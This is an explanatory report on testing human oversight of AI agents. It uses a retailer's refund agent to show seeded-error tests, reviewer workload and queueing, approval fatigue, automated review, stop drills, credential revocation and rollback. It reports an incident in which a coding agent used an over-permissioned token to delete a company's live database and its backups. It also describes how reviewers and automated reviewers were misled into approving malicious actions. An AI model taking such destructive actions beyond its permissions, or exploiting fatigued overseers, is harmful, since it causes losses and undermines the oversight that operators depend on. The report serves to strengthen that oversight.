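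Drawing planted claims from the retailer's past cases makes them more realistic. But the retailer knows about those cases because somebody caught them, so they are probably easier to catch than the ones it missed. To compensate, it can ask people who know the business, such as fraud investigators, to write harder ones. Before the test, it can mix some planted claims with real ones and ask experienced staff who aren't taking part to pick out the fakes. If they do better than guessing, the planted claims need more work. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images once average scores approach 90%, and the same approach would suit the retailer's planted claims.

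Planting 60 claims in two weeks would also raise the share of wrong claims in the queue from 1% to about 3%. People are worse at noticing things that rarely appear, so reviewers may do better during the test than in an ordinary fortnight. Planting fewer claims over a longer period reduces this effect but delays the result.

The most realistic alternative is to have the second team recheck every held claim for two weeks. That would avoid invented cases, but only about 28 of the 2,800 claims would be wrong. If reviewers had caught 21 of them, the hit rate would again be 75%, with an interval from 57% to 87%. The retailer would have rechecked 2,800 claims to get a less precise estimate than it got from planting 60. It makes more sense to recheck a few hundred approved claims each month, mainly to find kinds of error that nobody had thought to plant.

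The retailer can also copy the airport's covert tests by asking a few trusted people to buy goods and submit false claims as ordinary customers would. This tests the whole process, including whether the agent holds the claim. It costs more per case, and staff must be ready to stop or recover any payment the agent makes. If these claims get through much more often than the planted ones, the retailer should lower its estimate of the reviewers' hit rate. The planted claims are still useful for comparing months, provided their difficulty stays about the same.

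## Checking that reviewers can keep up with the agents

The retailer's reviewers rejected 75% of the planted wrong claims during a fortnight when they received about 200 claims a day. They may do worse in January, when customers return Christmas presents and the agent holds 300 claims a day for review. The agent can handle the extra refunds without slowing down, but the two reviewers will have to hurry, let claims wait or work longer. Before January, the retailer should work out how many claims its reviewers have time for, and test how well they perform when more arrive.

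### Calculating the load

Occupancy is the share of the reviewers' available time that the cases take up:

occupancy = (cases per day × minutes per case) / (reviewers × usable minutes each)

At three minutes each, 200 claims take ten hours to review. If each of the two reviewers has six usable hours after breaks, meetings and other duties, they have twelve hours between them, so their occupancy is 83%.

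At this pace they can review at most 240 claims a day. With 300 claims a day, they must either cut the review time to 2.4 minutes per claim or leave 60 unreviewed each day, which would create a backlog of 300 after a five-day week.

The retailer should find the average time by timing a random sample of claims from start to finish, including any phone calls to shops. It should then calculate occupancy for its busiest days, since a yearly average can look manageable even if reviewers fall behind every January.

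### Why queues grow before reviewers run out of time

At 83% occupancy the reviewers have two spare hours a day, but they can't save that time for when claims arrive in bursts. If 15 claims arrive at once, most have to wait, even if none arrived in the previous 20 minutes. The less spare time there is, the longer a queue takes to clear. Suppose a busy morning leaves 30 claims waiting. At 200 claims a day, the reviewers can check 40 more than arrive, so they catch up in less than a day. At 228 a day they can check only 12 more than arrive, so catching up takes two and a half days.

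Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to people who review AI work. The average wait before a review starts is

wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × s

where ρ is the occupancy, s is the average time the team takes per case, and c is the standard deviation of that time divided by its average. Two reviewers who take three minutes per claim finish one every 1.5 minutes, so s is 1.5. If c is 1, the waits are as follows.

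| Claims per day | Occupancy | ρ / (1 − ρ) | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50% | 1 | 1.5 minutes |
| 200 | 83% | 5 | 7.5 minutes |
| 216 | 90% | 9 | 13.5 minutes |
| 228 | 95% | 19 | 28.5 minutes |
| 240 | 100% | no limit | keeps growing |

Going from 200 claims a day to 228 adds 14% to the work but nearly quadruples the wait. The wait also grows when some claims take much longer than others. If 19 claims in 20 take about 1.6 minutes and the twentieth takes half an hour, the average is still three minutes, but the wait at 200 claims a day rises to about 20 minutes.

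These figures are approximate, because the formula assumes that claims arrive at random around a steady average and that two reviewers work like one person at double speed. Half an hour's wait hardly matters for a refund, but it could matter a great deal for an agent repairing a website that is down. For the retailer, the greater danger is that reviewers will rush to shorten the queue.

### Measuring how much accuracy falls under load

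Bartolucci and Vivo show that reviewers who weigh the cost of errors against the cost of delay will check less as the queue grows. They pass more low-risk work unread and spend less time on the rest. This is a result about a model, with no observations of real reviewers, but the model is useful for estimating what hurrying costs. It gives the share of errors that reviewers miss after r minutes as

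p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) e^(−κr)

where p₀ is the share they miss with no review, p∞ is the share they would miss however long they looked, and κ is how quickly they find errors.

Suppose the retailer's reviewers miss 10% of wrong claims however long they look, and all the wrong claims they don't look at. They missed 25% at three minutes per claim, so κ must be about 0.6. At 2.4 minutes per claim, they would miss about 31%. Three of the 300 claims each day are wrong, so the retailer would pay about 0.94 wrong claims a day. That is nearly double the 0.5 a day when it held 200 claims, though the number of claims rose by 50%.

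The retailer needs to test whether its own reviewers follow this curve. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends establishing the right answer for past cases with ample time and resources, then comparing it with what reviewers catch at their normal workload. The retailer can make the same comparison by planting wrong claims at both loads. It can create a 300-claim day by holding for review 100 refunds the agent would normally pay automatically. Giving the reviewers 200 claims and only four hours each would also leave 2.4 minutes per claim, but they would be less tired than they are in the sixth hour.

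Small tests will detect only large drops. With 60 planted claims at each load, the retailer has an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to about 51%. Detecting a fall to 65% with the same probability would take about 325 claims at each load, which means combining several busy periods. The retailer is unlikely to find a published figure to use instead. Dhanorkar and Passi note that most research on human oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks in controlled studies.

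Once the retailer knows what load its reviewers can handle, it can set a maximum. Reid and colleagues suggest tracking how long requests have waited, how long reviewers spend on each, how often they override the agent and how many planted errors they catch. If the load passes the maximum, the retailer slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers.

### Whether approval becomes routine

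Even reviewers who have enough time may stop looking carefully because nearly every request is harmless. The best published data on this are about coding agents and come mostly from companies that sell an automated alternative to human approval.

In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely reason, though testers who clicked through requests quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50.

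Anthropic's finding that users approve 97% of requests covers only the requests they see, and many users have arranged to see fewer. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything, for example by allowing any command run through Python. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff.

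Some of these users may be supervising in another way. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. They had partly moved from approving each action (being in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (being on the loop).

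Sending more actions for approval can make an agent less safe if the reviewer's attention runs out. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with 125 coding actions, having labelled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes for the first 25 reviews, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum reliability of 20%. When the reviewer received every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it received only the riskiest 64% of actions.

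Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about people. The proportions also differ from the retailer's, since two-thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, whereas only one in a hundred of the retailer's held claims is wrong. But another run of the simulation suggests a useful test. An attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones, and a reviewer who had to check most of them approved the malicious one 40% of the time. A dishonest customer could submit a wrong claim during the January rush, so the retailer should plant some claims late on its busiest days and score them separately.

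### The CASE framework's inequalities

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, try to state mathematically when people can oversee a group of agents. They start from the Law of Requisite Variety, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s: a controller can keep a system within bounds only if its range of responses matches the range of disturbances. They express this first as

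H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O)

H is entropy, a measure of how varied something is. H(A) is the variety of the agents' behaviour, H(O) is the variety of the overseers' responses, and H(A | O) is the variety that remains in the agents' behaviour once the overseers' response is known.

This inequality always holds, so it can't distinguish good oversight from bad. The right-hand side is the amount of information that the overseers' responses carry about the agents' behaviour, which is never more than H(O). If reviewers approve everything, for instance, their responses never vary and carry no information about the agents' behaviour, so both sides are zero and the condition still holds.

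Telukunta and colleagues' other version can fail:

V_human × G ≥ V_agents

V_human is the variety people can handle unaided, V_agents is the variety the agents produce at their peak, and G is the gain from tools such as summaries, automatic sorting and escalating only exceptions. The paper gives no unit for V. If the retailer uses claims per day, V_human is 240 and V_agents is 300 in January, so G must be at least 300 / 240 = 1.25. A better review screen would provide this gain if it cut the time per claim from 3 minutes to 2.4 without lowering the hit rate.

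Counting claims is a simplification because it measures volume rather than variety. Overseeing 300 familiar claims may be easier than overseeing 50 that involve a new type of fraud. With claims as the unit, the inequality adds little to the occupancy formula except the need to plan for the peak.

The framework also lets the number of agents change over time:

G(t) ≥ V_agents(n(t)) / V_human

Here n(t) is the number of agents running at time t. If the retailer adds an agent for exchanges that holds another 200 cases a day, each taking three minutes to review, the required gain rises to 500 / 240, or about 2.1. Telukunta and colleagues argue that organisations which make agents very easy to launch will outgrow their oversight unless they fund oversight and easy launching together, and that any shortfall in oversight should block deployment.

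They did not test the inequalities. They classified 62 published agent failures and found that weak human supervision played a part in 69%, though it was the primary cause in only two failures. AI models did the initial coding, and the lead author settled disagreements. They also scored 35 companies' deployments from public documents and put all 35 in the lowest band of their maturity scale, but they counted anything undocumented as absent. Nobody measured V or G in any organisation, so we don't know whether organisations that fail the inequality have more agent failures.

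### What organisations do when review becomes a bottleneck

One response is to stop approving each action and supervise from a distance. OutSystems' *Agentic AI Goes Mainstream in the Enterprise* reports that 52% of organisations rely on this human-on-the-loop model. OutSystems sells software for building applications and agents. It commissioned the survey, which 1,879 IT leaders answered in December 2025 and January 2026, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Enterprises mainstream agentic AI, but concerned about sprawl*. Insurance Edge's *OutSystems Releases State of Development Report 2026* (2026) prints the same 52% as "human-in-the-loop", which would mean nearly the opposite, but this is probably a mistake because the rest of the sentence describes "reduced direct oversight".

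Some of these organisations may supervise from a distance because they could not build a way to pause the agent, so the 52% does not show that they had too few reviewers. OutSystems' *New Global Research* reports that 66% of respondents in the same survey said human-in-the-loop checkpoints were technically difficult to build.

A VentureBeat survey suggests that organisations became more cautious during 2026. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 32% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents already allowed some changes to live systems on automated checks alone, limited to specific low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% were building towards this within a year. The combined share, 56%, was down from 75% in July, while the share expecting to keep human review rose from 20% to 42%.

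The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with such agents. If July's group was the same size and both were random samples, the 19-point fall would have a margin of error of about 12 points. But the surveys used separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. In June the share was two-thirds, according to a report reprinted in Machine Learning Times, so it rose before it fell. Swings this large within three months are probably partly due to differences in who answered. Plumb notes that the fall also appears among respondents with the final say on AI purchases (from 88% to 61%), so a change in the mix of job roles does not fully explain it.

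### Comparing the remedies

The table shows estimates of what the retailer's options would achieve if 300 claims were held each day and three of them were wrong. The assumptions about review time are the same as before.

| Response | Minutes per claim reviewed | Wrong claims paid per day | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 300 faster | 2.4 | 0.94 | Plant claims at the higher load |
| Add a third reviewer | 3 | 0.75 | Plant claims for the new team |
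| Remove an approval point that holds 100 claims | 3 | 1.5, if they are wrong as often as the rest | Recheck the released claims |
| Release the 100 lowest-risk claims | 3 | 0.83, if one in 1,000 is wrong | Plant claims before the risk scoring |
| Review a random 200 | 3 | 1.5 | Stage a fault and time its discovery |
| Use an automated first review that refers 30 claims | 3 or more | 0.57 to 0.98 | Plant claims before the automated review |

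Customers may learn that the retailer has removed an approval point. If the retailer stops holding claims without receipts, dishonest customers can leave the receipt out. A recheck in the first week would not reveal this, so the retailer should repeat it after a few months.

Reviewing by risk is better only if the risk scoring is good. Releasing 100 claims is better than hurrying through all 300 if fewer than about one in 390 of the released claims is wrong. To show this with 95% confidence, the retailer would have to recheck nearly 1,200 released claims and find none wrong. People may also disagree about which actions are risky. When Turan had an AI model label the 125 coding actions in the role of three different reviewers, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 where 1 is perfect agreement.

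Random sampling stops few wrong refunds, but it is a good way to notice that an agent has started to go wrong. Before January, the reviewers' two spare hours a day are enough to check 40 of the 1,800 automatic refunds. Those refunds have already gone out, so the checks can wait for quiet moments without lengthening the queue. If staff investigated whenever they found two or more wrong refunds in a day's sample, they would investigate on about 2% of days at the normal error rate of one in 200. If a fault made one refund in 20 wrong, they would have a 60% chance of noticing on the first day.

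Automated first review reduces human reviewers' workload the most. OpenAI's version is a separate agent that judges any action reaching outside a restricted area of the computer. In an example from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of a coding agent's 10,000 actions needed review. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused seven. The coding agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, which left people with three requests to handle instead of 720.

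Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewing agent approved 99.1% of real requests and refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far. Users had approved all the real requests, so the 99.1% measures agreement with people who may have approved them without checking. Testers also found ways to mislead the agent into approving commands. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a similar system at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. They ran the same cases repeatedly and treated a mixture of approvals and refusals as a sign that the instructions were unclear. The retailer could do this with its own automated review, but it would also need a hit rate, which Gomes and McPeak do not publish.

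Adding an automated stage can lower the overall hit rate, because a wrong claim that it clears never reaches a person. If it refers 90% of wrong claims and reviewers still catch 75% of those, the two stages together catch 67.5%, which is less than reviewers catch by hurrying. With only 30 claims to review, however, the reviewers could spend much longer on each. If that raised their own hit rate to 90%, the combined rate would be 81%, just above the retailer's target. The benefit depends on whether the retailer lets reviewers spend the saved time on the referred claims or moves them to other work.

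Reviewers who see fewer claims may also lose the skill to judge them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this to the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operators are when they have to step in. Reid and colleagues suggest keeping some decisions for people to make themselves. The retailer could give reviewers 20 ordinary claims a day without the agent's summary or recommendation, which would take them an hour.

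## Testing whether an agent can be stopped and its actions undone

If the refund agent develops a fault at night, while the reviewers are asleep, the retailer's loss depends on how quickly somebody stops the agent and how much of the money staff can recover. In a stop drill, staff halt an agent, withdraw its access and try to reverse its actions, while an observer records how long each step takes and what goes wrong.

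### Six steps to time

A single overall time hides which step was slow, so the observer should time each one separately.

| Step | What the drill measures | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Time from the first wrong refund until a person recognises the problem | Alerts go to a mailbox that nobody reads at night |
| Decide | Time from then until someone orders a halt | Nobody on duty has the authority, or staff wait for proof |
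| Halt the agent | Time from the order until the last wrong payment leaves | Another agent carries on the task, or software restarts the first one |
| Withdraw its access | Time until every system refuses the agent's credentials | Credentials outlive the agent |
| Undo what it did | Share of its actions that staff reverse, and the time this takes | The action is irreversible, or nobody can list what the agent did |
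| Restore the service | Time until customers receive correct refunds again | Staff cannot do the agent's volume of work by hand |

The halting step ends when refunds stop going out, which may be well after someone presses the stop button. If the agent puts refunds in a queue that the payment software empties once an hour, up to 75 more could go out after the agent has stopped.

Staff don't have to follow the order in the table. Removing the agent's permission to pay may stop payments sooner than shutting the agent down. But the agent would still be running and might email customers promising refunds that never arrive, so the observer should also look for half-finished cases.

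### Which step is worth shortening

The agent pays 1,800 automatic refunds a day, or 75 an hour. The cost of a fault is

loss = wrong refunds per hour × average refund × hours until payments stop × share not recovered

Suppose a fault makes every refund wrong. Staff take four hours to notice, half an hour to decide and half an hour to halt the agent. In those five hours the agent pays 375 wrong refunds, worth $18,750. If staff recover 60% of the money, the loss is

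75 × $50 × 5 × 0.4 = $7,500

Each hour therefore adds $1,500 to the loss, whichever step it belongs to. The table compares some improvements.

| Improvement | Loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $7,500 | |
| Halt in 1 minute instead of 30 | $6,775 | $725 |
| Decide and halt in 15 minutes altogether | $6,375 | $1,125 |
| Recover 80% of the money instead of 60% | $3,750 | $3,750 |
| Notice in 1 hour instead of 4 | $3,000 | $4,500 |

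The retailer's target was to halt the agent within 15 minutes of noticing a fault, but it takes an hour. Meeting the target would save only a quarter as much as noticing the fault three hours sooner.

Noticing sooner probably also makes the money easier to recover. Suppose staff can recover 90% of payments less than an hour old but only 52.5% of older ones, for an average of 60% over the five hours. If they noticed after one hour, they would recover about 71%, and the loss would be about $2,160 instead of $3,000.

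The retailer's monitor should flag 80% of wrong refunds within an hour. If it does, this fault would produce about 60 alerts from the first hour's payments alone. A four-hour delay would then mean nobody was reading the alerts, and the retailer might only need to add a phone call to someone on duty.

It could also let the payment software halt the agent automatically after, say, ten alerts in an hour. At the 0.4% false alarm rate used earlier, the monitor would raise about 14 alerts on a normal day, so false halts should be very rare. If every refund were wrong, the software would halt the agent after about ten minutes if the monitor flagged payments immediately, or after 70 minutes if each flag took the full hour.

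This rule would usually miss a smaller fault. If one refund in 20 were wrong, the monitor would raise only three or four alerts an hour. The agent would take 100 hours to pay out the same $18,750, and taking an hour to decide to stop the agent and then stop it would add only 1% to that. For slow faults, the retailer therefore benefits much more from better detection than from a faster stop button.

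### Discussion exercises and live drills

In a tabletop exercise, the people responsible talk through an imagined failure together, while in a live drill they stop a running agent.

Discussing how staff would stop the agent takes an afternoon and disrupts nothing. It may reveal that the night shift has no phone number for the payments team, or that the fraud manager and the customer service manager each expect the other to order the halt. It also lets staff consider failures that are too dangerous to stage. But it produces only estimates of how long each step would take. An engineer might say that cancelling the agent's key takes five minutes without knowing that the agent has three keys, and the discussion would not expose the mistake.

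A discussion exercise therefore provides evidence about the framework's design, but the retailer needs a live drill to find out whether staff can stop the agent.

For a live drill, a tester could send the agent a batch of false claims from invented customers, with payments blocked as in the seeded test. The monitor should raise alerts, and the staff on duty, who don't know the date of the drill, should respond as they would to a real fault. The observer takes the times from the payment software's records, because people remember them badly. One manager knows about the drill and can cancel it.

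The staff should halt the real agent. A half-hour stop delays about 38 genuine refunds, which the retailer can tolerate. A hospital may have to practise on a copy of its agent, but success with a copy does not prove that staff can cancel the live agent's credentials.

If the retailer announces the drill, staff will be awake and waiting for the alert. The drill can then measure how long they take to halt the agent and withdraw its access, but not how long they take to notice a fault or decide what to do. Those two steps took four and a half of the five hours in the example.

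One success within 15 minutes is also weak evidence that staff can manage it "at any hour". If they could do so on only 80% of nights, they would still pass three drills in a row about half the time. Showing with 95% confidence that they succeed on more than 80% of nights would take 14 passes in a row. Few retailers will run that many drills, so it makes sense to hold them at difficult times, such as a public holiday or a week when the engineer who usually handles the agent is away.

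### Who can order a halt at night

A night supervisor may see the alerts but still wait until morning for a manager's approval to stop the agent. In EY's March poll, half of technology executives said their AI governance leaders could halt important AI projects on their own authority, but that is little help overnight if those leaders are unavailable.

The retailer can work out how much evidence the supervisor should need before halting the agent. Halting it for an hour delays 75 refunds. If each delay costs 50 cents in complaints and lost goodwill, an unnecessary halt costs $37.50 an hour, compared with $1,500 an hour for letting the fault continue, so halting is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above 2.5%.

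Given these odds, the retailer should let anyone on duty halt the agent if they suspect a problem, but let only a manager decide whether to restart it. The drill will show whether people use this authority. A supervisor whose manager complained about the last false alarm may well hesitate to halt the agent, even though the policy allows it.

### Why halting an agent may leave its access in place

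An agent proves its identity to other systems with credentials, such as passwords, keys and temporary tokens. Shutting down the agent does not cancel these credentials, so an attacker who has copied a key can keep using it, and so can any other program that shares it.

*AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026) reports a November survey of 214 leaders for the company NewCore. Two in three could not cut an agent off in one step. At most of their companies, agents could sign in with the credentials of the person they worked for, and most used at least three sign-in methods at once. Staff might have to cancel the same agent's access separately in several systems, under a different name in each.

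A single-step off switch was nearly three times as common at companies where each agent had a named owner. Zorz notes that the survey cannot show whether the switches or the named owners came first. Well-organised companies may be more likely to have both. NewCore's chief executive recommends giving each agent its own identity, recording the owner in that identity, and refusing credentials to any agent without an owner.

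Companies appeared to separate agents' identities better in another survey, conducted by EMA for Cequence. In that survey, 54.5% of respondents said they required every agent to have a unique identity and enforced this, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. Another 32.2% had the requirement but did not enforce it consistently, and only 3% said that agents shared or inherited credentials. These results may differ from NewCore's because of the questions asked, since a company can require unique identities and still leave agents able to sign in as an employee.

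A drill can show whether a company's staff are able to withdraw an agent's access. After staff report that they have done so, the tester tries each of the agent's credentials in every system the agent used. The tester should also try sessions that were already open, because some systems accept a temporary token until it expires, even after staff have disabled the account.

The tester should also check whether other software restarts the agent or does its work. Many computer systems automatically restart a program that stops. The retailer's customer service agent might also respond to the unpaid refunds by sending vouchers for the same false claims. To catch either problem, the observer should count refunds, vouchers and store credit from every source for an hour after the halt.

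Cancelling an agent's credentials can also disable other systems that share them. If the refund agent and the website's checkout use the same key, cancelling it would stop the retailer from selling anything. Staff who know this will be slow to cancel the key, and others may cancel it without realising that they are shutting down the checkout. The retailer would do better to discover the shared key in a discussion or a check of its settings than in a live drill.

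An agent's access can remain after a company stops using the agent, even when nothing has gone wrong. EMA found that companies had paused or abandoned 30% of their agent pilots. Many of the companies had not cleaned up afterwards, although the pilots had credentials and access to live systems. A drill on the refund agent would not find this leftover access, so the retailer also needs to search for credentials that belong to no current agent.

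### Testing whether staff can undo the damage

Staff can restore a customer record from a backup and may recover a payment, but they cannot reverse a sent email. A rollback test should therefore cover each type of action separately and measure how much of its effect staff manage to undo.

Undoing an agent's actions first requires a list of them. In the EMA survey, 46% of respondents could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's actions over the previous 30 days, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents* reports that a Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by Aembit, found that more than two-thirds of organisations could not clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. If the retailer's records don't distinguish the agent's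 refunds from those made by staff, it may take money back from customers whom staff had correctly refunded.

The retailer can use its past attempts to estimate how much money it would recover. If it recovered 30 of 50 mistaken payments, its recovery rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 72%. The loss in the example could then be from about $5,200 to $10,100. The retailer can time the process with test payments to its own accounts, but these would make recovery look too easy, because a dishonest customer may empty the account first.

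Data can be just as hard to recover. In April 2026, an AI coding agent used one command to delete the live database and attached backups of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

According to an account by PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, reproduced by Readwise, the agent used a token that the company had created for routine work on web domains. The company had not realised that the token could also delete stored data. Railway, its cloud provider, kept the backups in the same storage volume as the database, so deleting the volume removed both. The latest backup that PocketOS could recover by itself was three months old.

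Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, far quicker than the four hours in the refund example but too late to prevent any of the damage. Nobody could have halted the agent in time. PocketOS needed a token with fewer permissions, an approval step before the deletion, or a way to undo it.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway first indicated that it could not recover the data, but later restored it, apparently in full. Railway explained that there had been no undo option because deletions through the API, the interface that programs use, were immediate and permanent, whereas customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to reverse the decision. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

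This is why a rollback test should use the same interface as the agent. If PocketOS had deleted a test volume through the website, it could have restored the volume and concluded that deletions were reversible. The same test through the API would have exposed the problem. Another Railway customer had already lost a database on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window covered only the website, and pointed to documentation that described API deletions as permanent.

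Recovery from one kind of deletion does not guarantee recovery from another. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data with a database command asked Railway for the same recovery PocketOS had received. Railway replied that the cases were very different, because the PocketOS agent had deleted the whole storage volume.

Backups also need to be tested, because they may not contain the data. *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected* describes a case, not involving an agent, in which the Railway customer mycal2 could not restore a database from its backups. Railway eventually found that the data had disappeared before the oldest backup was made, so every backup contained an empty database. It recovered the data another way. A tester should restore a backup in a separate place, open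 it and compare some records with the originals.

The test should also measure how much correct work the restoration destroys. If the retailer backs up its customer records at midnight and the agent corrupts them at two in the afternoon, restoring the backup erases 14 hours of genuine orders. Railway's documentation describes point-in-time recovery, which saves a continuous record of changes and can return a database to a chosen moment. The retailer could use it to restore the records to just before two o'clock. But if the agent had been corrupting a few records a day for a month, staff would have to correct them individually or lose a month of orders.

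### Running the service without the agent

Once the agent has stopped, 2,000 customers a day still expect their refunds. The two reviewers can handle only 240 a day, so 1,760 would go unprocessed. Managers who know this may delay a halt, hoping that the fault is minor.

The retailer could prepare a simpler fallback. Suppose ordinary software with fixed rules could safely pay 70% of the claims, such as first claims with a matching order. The other 600 would need five reviewers, so the retailer would have to borrow three people from other work. To test the plan, it could run without the agent for a morning, with those three people reviewing claims, and count the correct refunds paid. This would also show whether they still have accounts on the payment system and remember the refund policy.

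Staff should also test restarting the agent. They should first run the repaired agent on the claims it got wrong, with payments blocked. They can then give it a small share of new claims before it starts on the backlog. If the agent restarts with the fault still present and a day's claims waiting, it could pay wrong refunds much faster than the original 75 an hour.

### What organisations believe about their halting speed

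EconoTimes reports that 65% of respondents to EY's December survey said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately. When ISACA asked in its 2026 poll how quickly respondents could halt an AI system because of a security incident, 56% did not know, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer.

These results are compatible, because respondents who didn't know how fast their organisation could halt a system may work for one that could do it within an hour. The true share would be 32% if none of those organisations could, and 88% if all of them could. EY's 65% falls between the two. If the samples were otherwise alike, matching EY's figure would require nearly six in ten of the people who didn't know to work for organisations that could halt an agent immediately.

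However, the two surveys sampled different groups. EY surveyed only senior leaders at organisations that already used agents, according to Eclibra's *41% организаций доверяют ИИ-агентам существенные решения. Контроль есть у 6%* (2026), an AI-written Russian summary of the survey. ISACA polled auditors, security staff and other professionals about AI systems in general. A chief executive may answer yes because they know a stop button exists, while a security analyst at the same company may answer more carefully with "don't know" because nobody has ever timed it.

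EY's 65% and NewCore's finding that two in three leaders could not cut an agent off in one move can both be right, because EY's respondents could say yes if they could halt the agent or revoke its access. A company that can shut down an agent at once but needs an afternoon to cancel its credentials in five systems would count towards both figures.

The share is lower when the question also covers detecting the problem. SecurityInfoWatch reports that 32% of respondents to the EMA survey said they could detect and contain an agent's unauthorised action within minutes using automated tools. Nearly 55% said they would need hours and manual work, 8% would find the problem at a scheduled review, and 4% would learn of it only after measurable harm. This resembles the refund example, where most of the delay came before anyone tried to stop the agent.

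These are all estimates by people who may never have halted an agent. A survey would produce better evidence if it asked when staff last stopped a live agent, at what time of day, and how many minutes passed between the stop command and the agent's last action.

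## Who should do the testing and how long a result holds

The manager of the refund team knows the work best and could start testing tomorrow, but also has the most to lose from a bad score. An outside firm has less at stake but would need time to learn how the refund system works. Whoever runs the test, the result reflects the agent, the reviewers and the workload at the time, and any of these may soon change.

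### Comparing the testers

| Tester | Access | Independence | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team that runs the agent | Full, every day | None, since it marks its own work | Knows refunds, but may never have designed a test |
| Separate risk function | Broad, on request | Different manager, same employer | Knows fraud and controls, may not know agents |
| Internal audit | Broad, usually by right | Usually reports to the board | Good at sampling and evidence, often weaker on AI |
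| Paid outside auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Separate firm that the retailer pays | Has seen other companies' controls, but few auditors know agents well |
| Certifier | Documents, interviews and sampled records | Separate firm that the retailer pays | Knows the standard better than it knows refund fraud |
| Embedded assessor | Up to an employee's, for weeks or months | Depends on who pays and who controls publication | Often a specialist |

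A team that tests itself can get a flattering score without cheating, because its manager decides which claims to plant, when to plant them and which results to throw out. In the earlier seeded test, reviewers rejected 45 of 60 planted claims, or 75%. If the manager discards five of the missed claims because their receipts were "too blurred to be fair", the score rises to 45 out of 55, or 82%, even though the reviewers caught no more claims.

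The refund team still has to take part, because its engineers know how to put invented claims in the queue and block the payments, but the retailer can divide the work. Fraud investigators write the claims, the engineers load them, and the risk function keeps the list of planted claims and marks the results. Internal audit can later re-mark a sample of the results and read the reason for every discarded claim. In a firm too small for a risk function, the finance manager could keep the list.

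Banks have long separated the people who build a model from those who check it. SR 11-7, the 2011 US guidance to banks on model risk, called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who are objective, well informed and influential enough to get changes made. It also called for a review of each model at least once a year. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority set similar principles in SS1/23, which took effect in 2024. Regulators wrote both texts with models that produce estimates in mind, such as the chance that a customer will default on a loan, and neither text deals with agents. A bank could apply the same separation of roles to an agent, but it would have to devise its own tests of the agent's permissions or stop control.

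Outside testers make the most sense where mistakes do the most harm. Without oversight, wrong refunds would cost this retailer about $200,000 a year. If a firm charged $50,000 a year for testing, its testing would have to prevent a quarter of that loss to cover the fee. The retailer would probably do better to have its own staff run the tests and occasionally bring in an outsider to check their methods. A hospital whose agent suggests drug doses has much more reason to pay for an outside test.

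### What certificates and audit reports cover

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence about how an organisation manages AI in general. The certifier reads policies, interviews staff and samples records to check whether the organisation meets the standard. Certificates usually last three years, with a shorter check each year. The organisation chooses which activities the certificate covers, so anyone relying on it should first check that it covers the refund agent.

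The certifier does not normally plant wrong claims or halt the agent to test the oversight. A retailer whose reviewers caught 45 of 60 planted claims could still get the certificate if it had recorded the failure and was acting on it. That is a reasonable way to judge management, but a customer could easily mistake the certificate for proof that the oversight works.

A type 2 audit report provides better evidence that controls work in practice. The auditor tests whether particular controls worked as described over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists the exceptions. A retailer will mostly see such reports from its suppliers. For example, the company that hosts the refund agent might provide one for January to September, in which the auditor found that staff had approved every software change and promptly removed the access of people who left.

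The retailer learns nothing from this about its own reviewers. Type 2 reports often list controls that the supplier expects its customers to operate, and the auditor does not test those. Checking held claims could well be one of them. The report also covers only a fixed period. If the supplier changed the underlying model in October, after that period ended, a retailer reading the report in December has no evidence about how the supplier handled the change.

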